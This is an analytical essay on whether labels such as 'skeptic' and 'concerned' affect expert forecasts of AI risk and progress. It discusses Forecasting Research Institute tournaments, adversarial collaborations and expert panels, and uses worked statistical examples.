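Guilbeault, Woolley and Becker also write that exchanging probabilities helps people learn even when group identities are salient. Their evidence includes the sea-ice experiment, which two of them had worked on. On distance, people in that experiment learned with the labels in view, which fits this later reading much better than the claim that the improvements vanished.

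### A party's name on a policy

Other experiments test whether a label can shift a first answer. The researcher describes a policy to everyone, tells a random part of the sample that a party supports it, and compares the two groups' opinions. Experiments in many political systems have found that parties can change their followers' opinions of policies this way, and sometimes how their followers interpret facts.

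*The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion* reports an experiment on support for an energy law. How far people followed their party depended on whether the researchers had explicitly encouraged them to form an accurate opinion and whether the law's supporters came from both parties. Party loyalty will therefore tend to look stronger in an experiment where each party takes a clear side and nobody asks participants to be accurate.

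A party label should also have more effect when people know less about the policy. Someone who has never heard of an energy law can reasonably treat a trusted party's support as a sign that the law is good. Most people already have an opinion on abortion and learn little from the party's position. Two researchers could therefore get very different results by choosing different policies.

A strong party effect doesn't imply that people ignore arguments. Suppose 40% of people support a law when they are told nothing about it. Telling them that their party supports it adds 8 points, and a good argument against it subtracts 5. If the two effects are independent, 43% will support the law when they hear both. If party loyalty makes people ignore the argument, the figure will be closer to 48%. An experiment that varies only the party's position can't distinguish these possibilities. A researcher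 needs four groups, which hear neither, the party's position only, the argument only, or both.

The evidence that labels shift people's first answers is stronger than the evidence that labels block learning. Many experiments have found the first effect when voters judge policies, while the best-known evidence for the second comes from a study that failed to replicate. But opinions about policy depend partly on values, and a party's support is a legitimate guide to whether a law fits a voter's values, but a much worse guide to a probability. These experiments therefore make it plausible that a label could shift an AI forecast, but they don't show by how much.

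### Learning whom to trust

Some other evidence suggests that labels can interfere with learning. In the *Epistemic spillovers* experiments, participants could learn both other people's political views and how good they were at an unrelated task, classifying objects as "blaps" or not. In the first experiment, participants preferred to consult people who shared their politics, and those people influenced them more. This seems to be because participants wrongly believed those people were better at the task.

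This failure is more specific than the one in the sea-ice study. The participants were willing to learn from others, but politics distorted their view of who was worth learning from. Bonomi's experiments on trade and abortion suggest something similar, although in those experiments only disagreement had an effect.

Labels can also be useful, because people who speak against their usual side are especially informative. Suppose a new safety test gives a result that is either alarming or harmless, and a listener starts with a 10% probability that it is alarming. Pessimists call alarming results alarming 90% of the time, but say the same of harmless ones 50% of the time. Optimists do so 50% and 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, hearing "alarming" should raise the listener's probability to:

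- 17% if a pessimist said it
- 36% if an optimist said it
- 21% if the speaker is equally likely to be either

A listener who knows the labels should discount the pessimist and take the optimist very seriously. Hiding the labels would remove this information. Similarly, in one survey experiment on climate change, corrections were most persuasive when they came from Republicans speaking against their party's interest.

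Even if people do learn less from labelled opponents, they may have good reasons to discount them. The party logos in the sea-ice study can't have given participants such reasons, because they didn't show who had given which answer. Any harm the logos did must have come from reminding people of politics, or perhaps from suggesting that their peers were political opponents. A repeatable logo effect would therefore be much stronger evidence of bias than an effect of showing people's ideologies.

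### From voters to AI experts

AI experts know far more about their subject than most voters know about an energy law, so a label should shift their first answers less. They also have stronger opinions about which colleagues are reliable. A one-word label will add little to the opinions that come from years of reading each other's work.

Other differences could make labels matter more. The participants who forecast sea ice were paid for accuracy within minutes, which is impossible with forecasts for 2100. The energy-law experiment suggests that encouraging accuracy can weaken party loyalty. If so, loyalty to a camp may have more influence on forecasts that can't be checked for decades.

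Experimenters would also find it harder to vary the label and the forecast independently, because "doomer" describes the forecast itself. Few experts would believe that a doomer had forecast 0.1%, and calling someone who says 40% a doomer tells them almost nothing new. An experimenter could avoid this problem by using numbers that either camp might plausibly give, such as 5%, and randomly attributing each one to an optimist or a pessimist.

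Hiding labels may also be difficult. Panelists in a Delphi study can see the group's answers without knowing who gave them, much like participants in the unlabelled sea-ice networks. But the sea-ice participants were strangers, while prominent AI experts have often published their estimates and arguments. A colleague who reads an anonymous estimate of a 99.9% chance of doom, followed by a familiar argument that superintelligence is uncontrollable, may guess who wrote it.

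## AI forecasters sorted into skeptical and concerned groups

In 2023, researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute recruited two openly labeled groups of forecasters, AI "skeptics" and the "concerned." They had the groups argue for eight weeks and recorded everyone's forecasts before and after. The project was a response to the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where four months of discussion had changed few minds.

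### Experts and superforecasters in 2022

The tournament had four stages, Rose Hadshar explains in a post written with the institute. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups of either superforecasters or experts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), and later worked with the other type. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy, so anyone who thought the others were badly wrong about AI had a financial reason to convince them.

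The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a wider category of AI catastrophes, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Experts also rated nuclear and biological risks higher than superforecasters did, though the difference was smaller. Selection could easily explain these differences, because people who think a danger is serious are more likely to spend a career studying it.

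*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, so a lack of effort can't be the whole explanation. Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

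Critics thought the tournament was a poor test of whether the two sides could persuade each other. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about extinction from AI, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while working on a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, admitted he was unprepared to argue that AI was underhyped, after spending so much time on a forum where people took that for granted. If the critics were right, longer discussions with better advocates should have brought the two sides closer.

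### Recruiting two camps

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree.

The researchers chose 11 skeptics who had given human extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. For the concerned group, they asked staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, to recommend people. They then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. They expected the 11 people in this group to give an existential catastrophe more than a 10% chance.

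They therefore picked the skeptics by their forecasts and the concerned group mostly by reputation, which turned out to be an imperfect guide to its members' forecasts. The concerned group's first forecasts ranged from 4% to 65%, and the highest forecast among the skeptics was 3%. The closest forecasts from the two groups were only one percentage point apart, or about 0.3 in log odds.

All these forecasts were for an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. The study defined this as either extinction or "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world's population stays below a million, or its annual economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. A disaster that killed 90% of humanity would not count if the survivors rebuilt within a few centuries.

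Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their forecasts. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and managed an online forum, where they stepped in a few times when the discussion became combative. The skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century in history, and most of them attended question sessions with AI risk specialists. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

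### How far the forecasts moved

The table shows the groups' forecasts at the start and end of the project. The gaps in log odds are calculated from the medians and means.

| | Skeptics | Concerned | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, start | 0.10% | 25% | 24.9 | 5.81 |
| Median, end | 0.12% | 20% | 19.9 | 5.34 |
| Mean, start | 0.54% | 28.4% | 27.9 | 4.29 |
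| Mean, end | 0.46% | 23.8% | 23.3 | 4.21 |

The gap between the medians shrank by about 20% when measured in percentage points but only 8% in log odds. The concerned group accounts for almost all of the narrowing in percentage points, but the skeptics account for nearly 40% of it in log odds, because their median rose by a fifth, from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap between the means shrank by 16% in percentage points and only 2% in log odds, because the skeptics' mean fell even though their median rose. By any of these measures, most of the disagreement remained after eight weeks of argument.

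Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typo. In total, 11 people moved towards the other camp and four moved away from it. If each of the 15 had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least this uneven would happen about 12% of the time, so this split is only weak evidence that the discussion drew people together.

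Much of the movement also had little to do with the discussion. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI research now seemed more likely, and the others went from 25% to 20% and from 21% to 18%. These three changes add up to 38 percentage points, about three quarters of the total fall in the concerned group's forecasts. Without them, the group's mean would have fallen by only about one point.

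Of the other three, one had learned more about how often species went extinct after humans arrived, another now thought it more likely that AI would take control without causing an existential catastrophe, and the third gave no reason. So at most three of the 11 concerned participants may have changed their forecasts mainly because of something they heard or read during the project.

The good news about policy was relevant to the risk, and there is no sign that the concerned participants were looking for an excuse to lower their estimates. Such news is still a comfortable reason to lower an estimate, because a concerned forecaster can say that the world has become safer without admitting that the skeptics were right all along.

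### Skeptics who were worried

Several people in the skeptic group objected to the idea that they weren't concerned. One, whom the researchers call Gus, wrote, "For us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another, Blake, put "risk-concerned" in scare quotes because Blake was concerned too and was only "technically" a skeptic. A third thought governments should respond to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies just as they would to a 25% chance.

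The groups also agreed about how capable AI will become. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The label "AI skeptic" is therefore misleading if it is read as doubt that AI will become powerful.

The groups disagreed most about whether AI would kill everyone. The concerned group's median probability that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 was 12%, compared with 0.02% for the skeptics. For the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%. That gap is 3.8 in log odds, about a third smaller than the initial gap on existential catastrophe. Some skeptics thought that AI might kill billions of people but was unlikely to cause extinction.

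At a participant's suggestion, the researchers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next 1,000 years: extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, and a fall in human well-being to below 4 on a 10-point scale. The table gives each group's median probability that at least one of them would happen. The columns don't add up exactly, partly because the researchers took a separate median for each period.

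| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) drew attention to this result, noting that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years. The two groups' totals, 30% and 40%, differ by 0.44 in log odds, compared with 5.34 at the end of the project for existential catastrophe by 2100. The longer period explains only part of this change, since widening the set of outcomes while keeping the 2100 deadline already reduces the gap to about 1.9.

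The skeptics are more pessimistic than the concerned group about the period after 2100. This is partly because the concerned group expects any disaster to come early, which leaves less probability for later centuries. But even if the world reaches 2100 without any of these outcomes, the groups' medians imply that the skeptics would see roughly a 24% chance of one in the following nine centuries, compared with about 8% for the concerned group. A label based on forecasts for 2100 would misrepresent what these people expect for 2300.

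The skeptics also expect humans to stay in charge longer. The researchers asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, and three of the 11 skeptics said never. These dates are hard to interpret, since the change could come from AI seizing power or from people gradually choosing to leave most decisions to it. Some participants said they wouldn't necessarily regard the change as bad.

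### Talking about the other team

Participants knew which group they were in, and some wrote about "teams". Blake complained that the "risk-concerned team" spent "too much time in silos". The researchers also used the word, in a forecasting question about whether someone would find a solution to AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), as judged by experts chosen by the "AI concerned" team. In the project's data, which the Forecasting Research Institute published as *adversarial-collab*, a column headed "Camp" records each person's group.

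Participants understood each other despite the group labels. At the end of the project, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is very hard, and that the case for concern rests on theory with little evidence behind it. The concerned participants listed much the same arguments for the skeptics' side.

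The skeptics presented the concerned side about as well. They wrote that progress had been faster than predicted, that alignment is technically difficult, and that competition makes AI developers less careful. Blake wrote some of these arguments in the voice of a concerned participant annoyed by the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

Rosenberg and colleagues themselves compared the summaries. A stricter test would have asked outsiders to guess which summaries came from people who actually held the view described. Some participants also thought the other group had misunderstood them, but seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with how well the concerned group understood them, and only one was dissatisfied. Among the concerned, six were satisfied with the skeptics' understanding and three were dissatisfied. These results are evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because neither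 had listened to the other.

The 2023 project's results also count against unfamiliarity with AI safety as a general explanation for why some people worry less. Field found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risks. But the skeptics in the 2023 project spent a median of 80 hours reading and arguing about the subject, and their median forecast rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Unfamiliarity may still explain the views of many AI researchers who have never studied the subject, though the correlation in Field's survey could also arise because people who are already worried are more likely to study AI safety.

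### Whose change of mind would count

Participants considered dozens of possible cruxes, most of them about events before 2030. For each one, they estimated how likely it was to happen and how likely existential catastrophe would be if it did. The researchers then calculated how much each person could expect to learn from finding out whether it happened. An unlikely event could score low even if it would be very alarming.

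Each group's best crux with a 2030 deadline was whether people like its own members would change their minds. For the skeptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would, by 2030, put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more, up from about 0.4% in 2022. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five well-known alignment researchers would say their estimate of the risk had halved. The table gives the median answers.

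| | Chance that it happens | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Superforecasters become worried** | | | |
| Skeptics | 5% | 1.0% | 0.02% |
| Concerned | 30% | 28% | 17% |
| **Alignment researchers become less worried** | | | |
| Skeptics | 3% | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Concerned | 20% | 6% | 32% |

Seven of the nine skeptics who answered this question wouldn't change their forecasts if the alignment researchers became less worried. "They seem to think very differently to me," Gus explained, adding that if these researchers weren't convincing now, a change in their views might not be convincing either. The concerned group would give some weight to a change of view among superforecasters, but much less than to one among alignment researchers.

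Rosenberg and colleagues suggest two reasons why participants cared so much about their peers. One is social pressure to go along with people whose approval matters to them. The other is information. If people whose judgment you trust change their minds, they have probably seen good evidence, and you would probably find it convincing too. Deutsch and Gerard drew the same distinction in a study of students judging the lengths of lines. Rosenberg and colleagues think information is the more likely reason, but they have not yet been able to separate the two.

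The numbers slightly favour the explanation that concerned participants would treat a change in the alignment researchers' estimates as information, rather than just copy it. If the researchers halved their estimates, a concerned participant who copied them would go from 25% to about 12%. The median concerned participant would go to 6%, perhaps because they were imagining a breakthrough big enough to impress several researchers at once. But this is weak evidence, because the question also covers falls of much more than half, and copying one of those could also bring a participant down to 6%.

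An experiment could test whether peers influence skeptics through social pressure or only by signaling that evidence exists. Some skeptics would read a new safety study and make a forecast. The experimenter would then tell a random half of them that most superforecasters now put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% because of that study. If peers matter only as a sign of evidence, this news should have little effect, because the skeptics have already read the study. A large effect would suggest social pressure, although some skeptics might also conclude that they had misjudged the study.

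Even if participants care about their peers' opinions only as information, group membership strongly affects whose opinions they treat as informative. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the questions with known outcomes. This gives a skeptic little reason to prefer superforecasters, though the result covers only short-term questions, and the alignment researchers in the crux are a much narrower group than the tournament's experts.

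### What kept the groups apart

The two groups disagreed at first because of how they were selected. The skeptics had made their low forecasts in the tournament, months before anyone recruited them as skeptics, so the project's label can't have caused those forecasts. An earlier label effect is harder to rule out among the concerned. Many of them came from the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common, and for years before the project they may have thought of themselves as people who worry about AI.

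The project's labels could still have kept the groups from converging. Someone who had spent weeks representing a "skeptic" group might feel disloyal raising their forecast to 5%. The researchers had no control group of similar people who had the same calls and reading but never heard that there were two camps, so nobody knows whether unlabelled participants would have moved further.

A control group of the same size would probably have been too small to show whether the labels affected the forecasts. If individual changes in log odds have a standard deviation of 0.5, which is a guess, comparing 11 labelled skeptics with 11 unlabelled ones would give a margin of error of more than 0.4 on the difference. The skeptics' median moved by only 0.18 over the whole project. Reducing the margin to 0.15 would take about 85 people in each condition, or about 340 in total to test the concerned group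 as well.

An easier check would be to compare the 11 skeptics' tournament forecasts with their first forecasts in the project. If joining a skeptic group pushed them to a more extreme position, their forecasts should have fallen. The comparison would be imperfect, because the tournament asked about extinction and the project about a slightly wider set of outcomes. People chosen for very low forecasts also tend to give higher ones the next time, which could hide a small label effect.

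Karger and colleagues suggest that participants in 2022 kept their views because they faced little risk of embarrassment on distant questions and looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments are a poor fit for existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow.

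Lack of feedback can make a disagreement last longer, but it can't by itself explain why the two groups disagreed on some questions and not others. In the 2023 project, they almost agreed about how capable AI will be in 2100 but disagreed sharply about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Nobody can check either forecast yet. On the growth question, the concerned group gave probabilities from 15% to 75%, and the skeptics gave probabilities from 0.1% to 11.2%.

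The skeptical and concerned groups disagreed sharply about the danger that defines the two camps. Identity-protective cognition could explain this disagreement, but so could the simpler possibility that the groups reason about the danger differently.

The answers to one question about economic growth fit poorly with the identity explanation. The researchers asked whether such rapid growth would make participants more or less worried about an existential catastrophe, and both groups were divided. Among the concerned, five would become more worried and six less worried. Among the skeptics, five would become more worried, two would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their forecasts. People who were mainly defending a camp's position would presumably agree with their own side about what the evidence meant.

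Rosenberg and colleagues put much of the disagreement down to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned thought that base rates from the past would be little help with something as new as advanced AI, and pointed out that many large animals died out after humans arrived. A concerned participant called Teshi described the result as two styles of reasoning, "default-success" and "default-failure". An invented example shows how far apart these can lead:

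- **Default success:** A skeptic thinks four things must go wrong before humanity dies out, and gives each a 20% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of extinction is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.
- **Default failure:** A concerned forecaster thinks three things must go right for humanity to survive, and gives each a 90% chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of survival is 0.9³, or 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of extinction.

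Both forecasters multiply probabilities correctly, and neither seems especially gloomy or cheerful about any single step, but their forecasts are about as far apart as the two groups' medians. Discussing each step won't help much if they disagree about whether survival or extinction is the default.

Worldview therefore explains the gap better than the project's labels do, but belonging to a group may still have an effect. Participants may learn which default to use from the people they work with, and Rosenberg and colleagues list social incentives among the possible causes of the different worldviews. They also found that participants were poor at predicting what would change their minds. Concerned participants often expected particular AI policies to have little effect on their forecasts, but several later lowered their forecasts because of policy news. People may be equally bad at noticing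 how much their group affects them.

### Adversarial collaborations elsewhere

Researchers who disagree about other subjects don't often abandon their positions either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in psychology and economics. Tetlock also worked on the 2022 tournament and the 2023 project. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had promoted adversarial collaboration hoping it would make science more cumulative, but before this survey almost no research had examined what participants thought of it.

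Isch and colleagues asked the scholars whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% described a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, such as that each theory held in different conditions. One said that people don't change their minds much, but "just open them a little wider". None said the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents hadn't changed their views enough.

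The true rate at which people change their minds could well be lower. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people and heard back only from those whose projects had produced a publication or were close to it. Scholars who quit in anger, or who feared that their theory would fail, are missing. Respondents also judged for themselves whether they had changed their minds, and their accounts may be flattering.

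Half the participants in the 2023 AI project moved towards the other camp, but this figure isn't comparable with the 34% for scholars. A forecaster who goes from 0.10% to 0.12% counts as having moved, while a scholar who became 2% less confident in a theory would probably report no change. Most of the scholars also had the advantage of designing studies together and collecting new data. The AI forecasters could exchange arguments and read the news, but they couldn't run an experiment to find out what will happen by 2100.

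If scholars often keep their theories after seeing the results of an experiment they helped design, the small movement in the AI project is less surprising. Forecasters would probably have kept their views after a few video calls even if no one had called them skeptics.

The method could also strengthen the camps it brings together. Someone has to define two sides, recruit people to represent them, and often appoint a neutral arbiter. One of the scholars disliked how this promotes the idea that there are "two (and only two) 'sides'" to an argument. An arbiter who had worked on several projects said the results usually suggested both sides had been exaggerating beforehand. For AI forecasts, researchers could avoid some of this by pairing people who disagree about a particular question, such as whether AI systems will seek power, without first sorting everyone by their forecast of doom. Blake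 and the least worried of the "concerned" might then have been on the same side.

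## How much disagreement group membership explains

The two groups in the 2023 project were chosen partly for their forecasts, so the gap between them doesn't show how well group membership normally predicts a person's forecast. Researchers can test this by sorting experts by something other than their forecasts, such as profession. Many people assume that economists doubt AI will progress quickly and that staff at AI companies expect it to. If they are right, the average forecasts of economists and AI company staff should be far apart, and people within each group should mostly agree.

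### Splitting disagreement in two

The variance of a set of forecasts is their average squared distance from the overall mean. It is the sum of a between-group part, which depends on how far apart the groups' averages are, and a within-group part, which depends on how far forecasts are from their own group's average. The between-group part divided by the total variance is the share of disagreement that group membership explains.

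Suppose three economists and three AI engineers estimate the chance that AI will do most office work by 2040. The numbers are invented.

| | Forecasts | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10%, 20%, 30% | 20% |
| Engineers | 20%, 30%, 40% | 30% |

The overall average is 25%, and the variance splits like this:

- Total: (15² + 5² + 5² + 5² + 5² + 15²) / 6 = 91.7
- Between groups: both averages are 5 points from 25%, so 5² = 25
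- Within groups: (10² + 0² + 10²) / 3 = 66.7

Profession therefore accounts for 25/91.7, or 27%, of the disagreement. Engineers expect more from AI than economists do on average, but most of the disagreement is among people in the same profession.

Suppose a journalist ignores the professions and calls the three lowest forecasters "skeptics" (10%, 20% and 20%) and the three highest "enthusiasts" (30%, 30% and 40%). The forecasts are the same, but the between-group variance rises to 69.4, so the camps account for 76% of the disagreement. Sorting people by their answers will always produce groups that account for a large share of the disagreement.

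A label effect would raise the share further. If each person moves 30% of the way towards their camp's average, the averages don't change, the variance within camps falls by about half, and the camps' share rises from 76% to 86%. A high share can therefore come from sorting, labels or both.

### Professions in the expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers. Across the first three surveys, the Forecasting Research Institute compared every pair of these professions on each forecast that clearly implied faster or slower AI progress. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the differences as small and reports that reweighting the sample to resemble the wider population of experts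 left its main conclusions unchanged.

If the professions didn't differ, about 20 of the 408 comparisons would be significant by chance. The chance of 32 or more would be only about 1% if the comparisons were independent, but they aren't. An unusually cautious set of economists, for example, would affect three comparisons on every related question. So some real differences may exist, but they are probably small.

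The panel's second survey had between 57 and 97 respondents in each profession, so small samples are probably not the only reason for the lack of significant results. With 60 people in each of two groups, a comparison would detect a gap of half a standard deviation nearly 80% of the time. That gap would account for only about 6% of the variance in the two groups' forecasts. If the professions regularly differed by that much, far more than 32 comparisons would have been significant, so profession probably accounts for less than 6% of the disagreement on most questions.

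The experts disagreed widely. They estimated the probability that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave 30% or less. They also forecast AI-discovered drugs' share of the sales of newly approved drugs in 2040. The top quarter forecast at least 50%, and the bottom quarter 10% or less.

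On many questions, experts gave a range as well as a central forecast. Murphy and colleagues also attribute 51% of the total variation to differences between individual forecasters and 49% to each forecaster's own uncertainty, but neither figure measures how much professions differ.

When experts forecast the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the middle half of their central forecasts ran from 9% to 30%. The typical expert's own range, from the 25th to the 75th percentile, was 9% to 28%, so the typical expert was about as unsure of their own forecast as the experts were divided. Sorting them into camps would hide this uncertainty, because a label like "skeptic" makes a tentative forecast sound firm.

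The panel is a weak test of the stereotype that people who build the most advanced AI expect the fastest progress, because only 20 of its 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The stereotype may come from the leaders of top AI companies, who predict much faster progress than the median expert. But their public predictions are a poor guide to what their staff would say in a survey.

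### Economists and AI experts on economic growth

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) made a more detailed comparison in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 27 AI industry staff, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took respondents eight hours on average. In most of the analysis, the researchers combined the industry and policy groups as "AI experts".

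Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual US economic growth, averaged over the five years leading up to the date.

| | 2030 | 2050 | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
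| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The researchers conclude that differences between the groups are small relative to the disagreement within them. For example, the average probability given to the slow scenario for AI progress ranged from 38% among AI experts to 45% among superforecasters. The middle half of economists' answers ranged from 17% to 60%, as did the middle half of AI experts' answers. If each group's answers roughly follow a bell curve and all four groups count equally, group membership explains only about 1% of the variation in these forecasts.

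The last column of the table gives the stereotype some support. When everyone assumes rapid progress, AI experts expect growth of 5.3% in 2050 and economists expect 3.5%. AI experts also expect higher unemployment in that scenario (8% against 6%) and a smaller share of output going to workers (40% against 45%). These differences largely disappear from the ordinary forecasts, partly because people gave the rapid scenario a low probability (14% on average among economists).

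Even so, calling these economists "AI skeptics" would be misleading. On average, they gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance. The AI experts gave it 62%, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. The economists expected similar technology but thought it would change the economy less. Their most common reason was that powerful technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and personal computers did.

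An individual forecaster can also hold both optimistic and pessimistic views. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expects driverless cars to take over nearly all ride-hailing eventually, but thinks dealing with regulators city by city will keep their share of trips below 7% in 2027. Someone who heard only one of these forecasts might call him an optimist or a pessimist, depending on which one they heard.

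Karger and colleagues also decomposed the variance in economists' forecasts. For growth in 2030, about 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty and 16% from disagreement between economists. Nearly all of that disagreement was about how fast the economy would grow in a given AI scenario rather than how likely each scenario was. This contradicts Cunningham's 2025 claim that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mainly disagree about how quickly AI will improve.

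The contrast may be slightly overstated. Each scenario combined robotics with skills such as coding, so two economists who both assumed "rapid" progress could have imagined different technology. But the economists' written explanations suggest most understood the scenarios in similar ways.

The survey's design may also explain part of the agreement between groups. The survey displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that forecasters may have relied on those data too much. If everyone started from recent growth of about 2.4% and adjusted only slightly, the groups would look more alike than they are. Selection is also a concern, because only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. People willing to spend a working day on forecasts may be unusually careful, whatever their profession.

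The groups differed far more about policy than about growth. While 57% of the public supported a guaranteed government job for anyone who wants one, 14% of economists did. The public's median growth forecasts are close to the economists', but someone who heard the two groups argue about job guarantees could easily conclude that the public expects a much bigger upheaval.

### When a profession is also a camp

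These studies group experts by profession rather than by camp, so they test stereotypes about economists and AI staff, not the effect of labels. If every profession had the same mix of optimists and pessimists, profession would explain none of the disagreement, even if the labels strongly affected forecasts. Belonging to a profession also puts less pressure on forecasters than belonging to a camp, because an economist can predict 10% growth without ceasing to be an economist.

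AI safety research is an exception, because many people take it up after becoming worried about AI. In Field's survey, AI experts rated their agreement with various statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for four of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
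| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

The averages and group sizes that Field reports imply that profession accounts for about 21% of the variation in answers to the first statement. Without the safety researchers, it accounts for about 1%. Academics' and engineers' answers are as hard to tell apart here as those of the professions in the larger panel. The safety researchers' answers are clearly different, but there were only about ten of them and most came from a single fellowship programme.

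Safety researchers can stand out because people already worried about AI choose the field, and working among worried colleagues could then strengthen that worry. A one-time survey can't separate these two effects. Researchers would have to survey people before they entered the field and again a few years later, along with similar people who took other jobs.

Field identified two worldviews among experts, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent, by looking at which beliefs tend to go together. This doesn't show that experts fall into two camps, because beliefs can go together without people dividing into types. Taller people tend to be heavier, for instance, but most people are of middling height and weight, so they don't form two distinct groups.

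Many of the experts held beliefs from both worldviews. While 43% agreed with the "tool" view that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77% agreed with the "agent" view that technical AI researchers should be concerned about those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. They may think the risks are exaggerated but still deserve attention, which is a sensible position that neither name describes.

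The Forecasting Research Institute's planned analysis of "schools of thought" would be a better test, because it would use actual forecasts from hundreds of experts. The institute doesn't appear to have published it yet. Once it does, researchers could test whether a school predicts anything beyond the answers used to define it. They could sort experts by their forecasts on half of the questions and see how well the schools predict their forecasts on the other half.

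Karger and colleagues divided the economists in their study into two halves by the probability they gave to rapid AI progress. The half that thought rapid progress more likely predicted slightly higher economic growth and slightly lower labour force participation, but the two halves' forecasts overlapped considerably. Even a label based directly on an economist's view of AI progress was therefore a weak predictor of their economic forecasts.

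### Reputations that go out of date

The 2022 tournament gave superforecasters a reputation for skepticism about AI. In the panel's first surveys in 2025, they still usually expected less progress than experts when the two groups differed. The median superforecaster thought driverless cars would provide 8% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median expert thought 20%. On at least one question, though, superforecasters already expected more progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that they expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 45% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

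By spring 2026, superforecasters' views on AI progress no longer fit their reputation. The median superforecaster expected AGI in 2047 and the median expert in 2050, assuming that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median member of each group gave such agreement an 80% chance. Superforecasters also expected AI to reach 80% reliability by 2028 on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while experts expected this by 2030.

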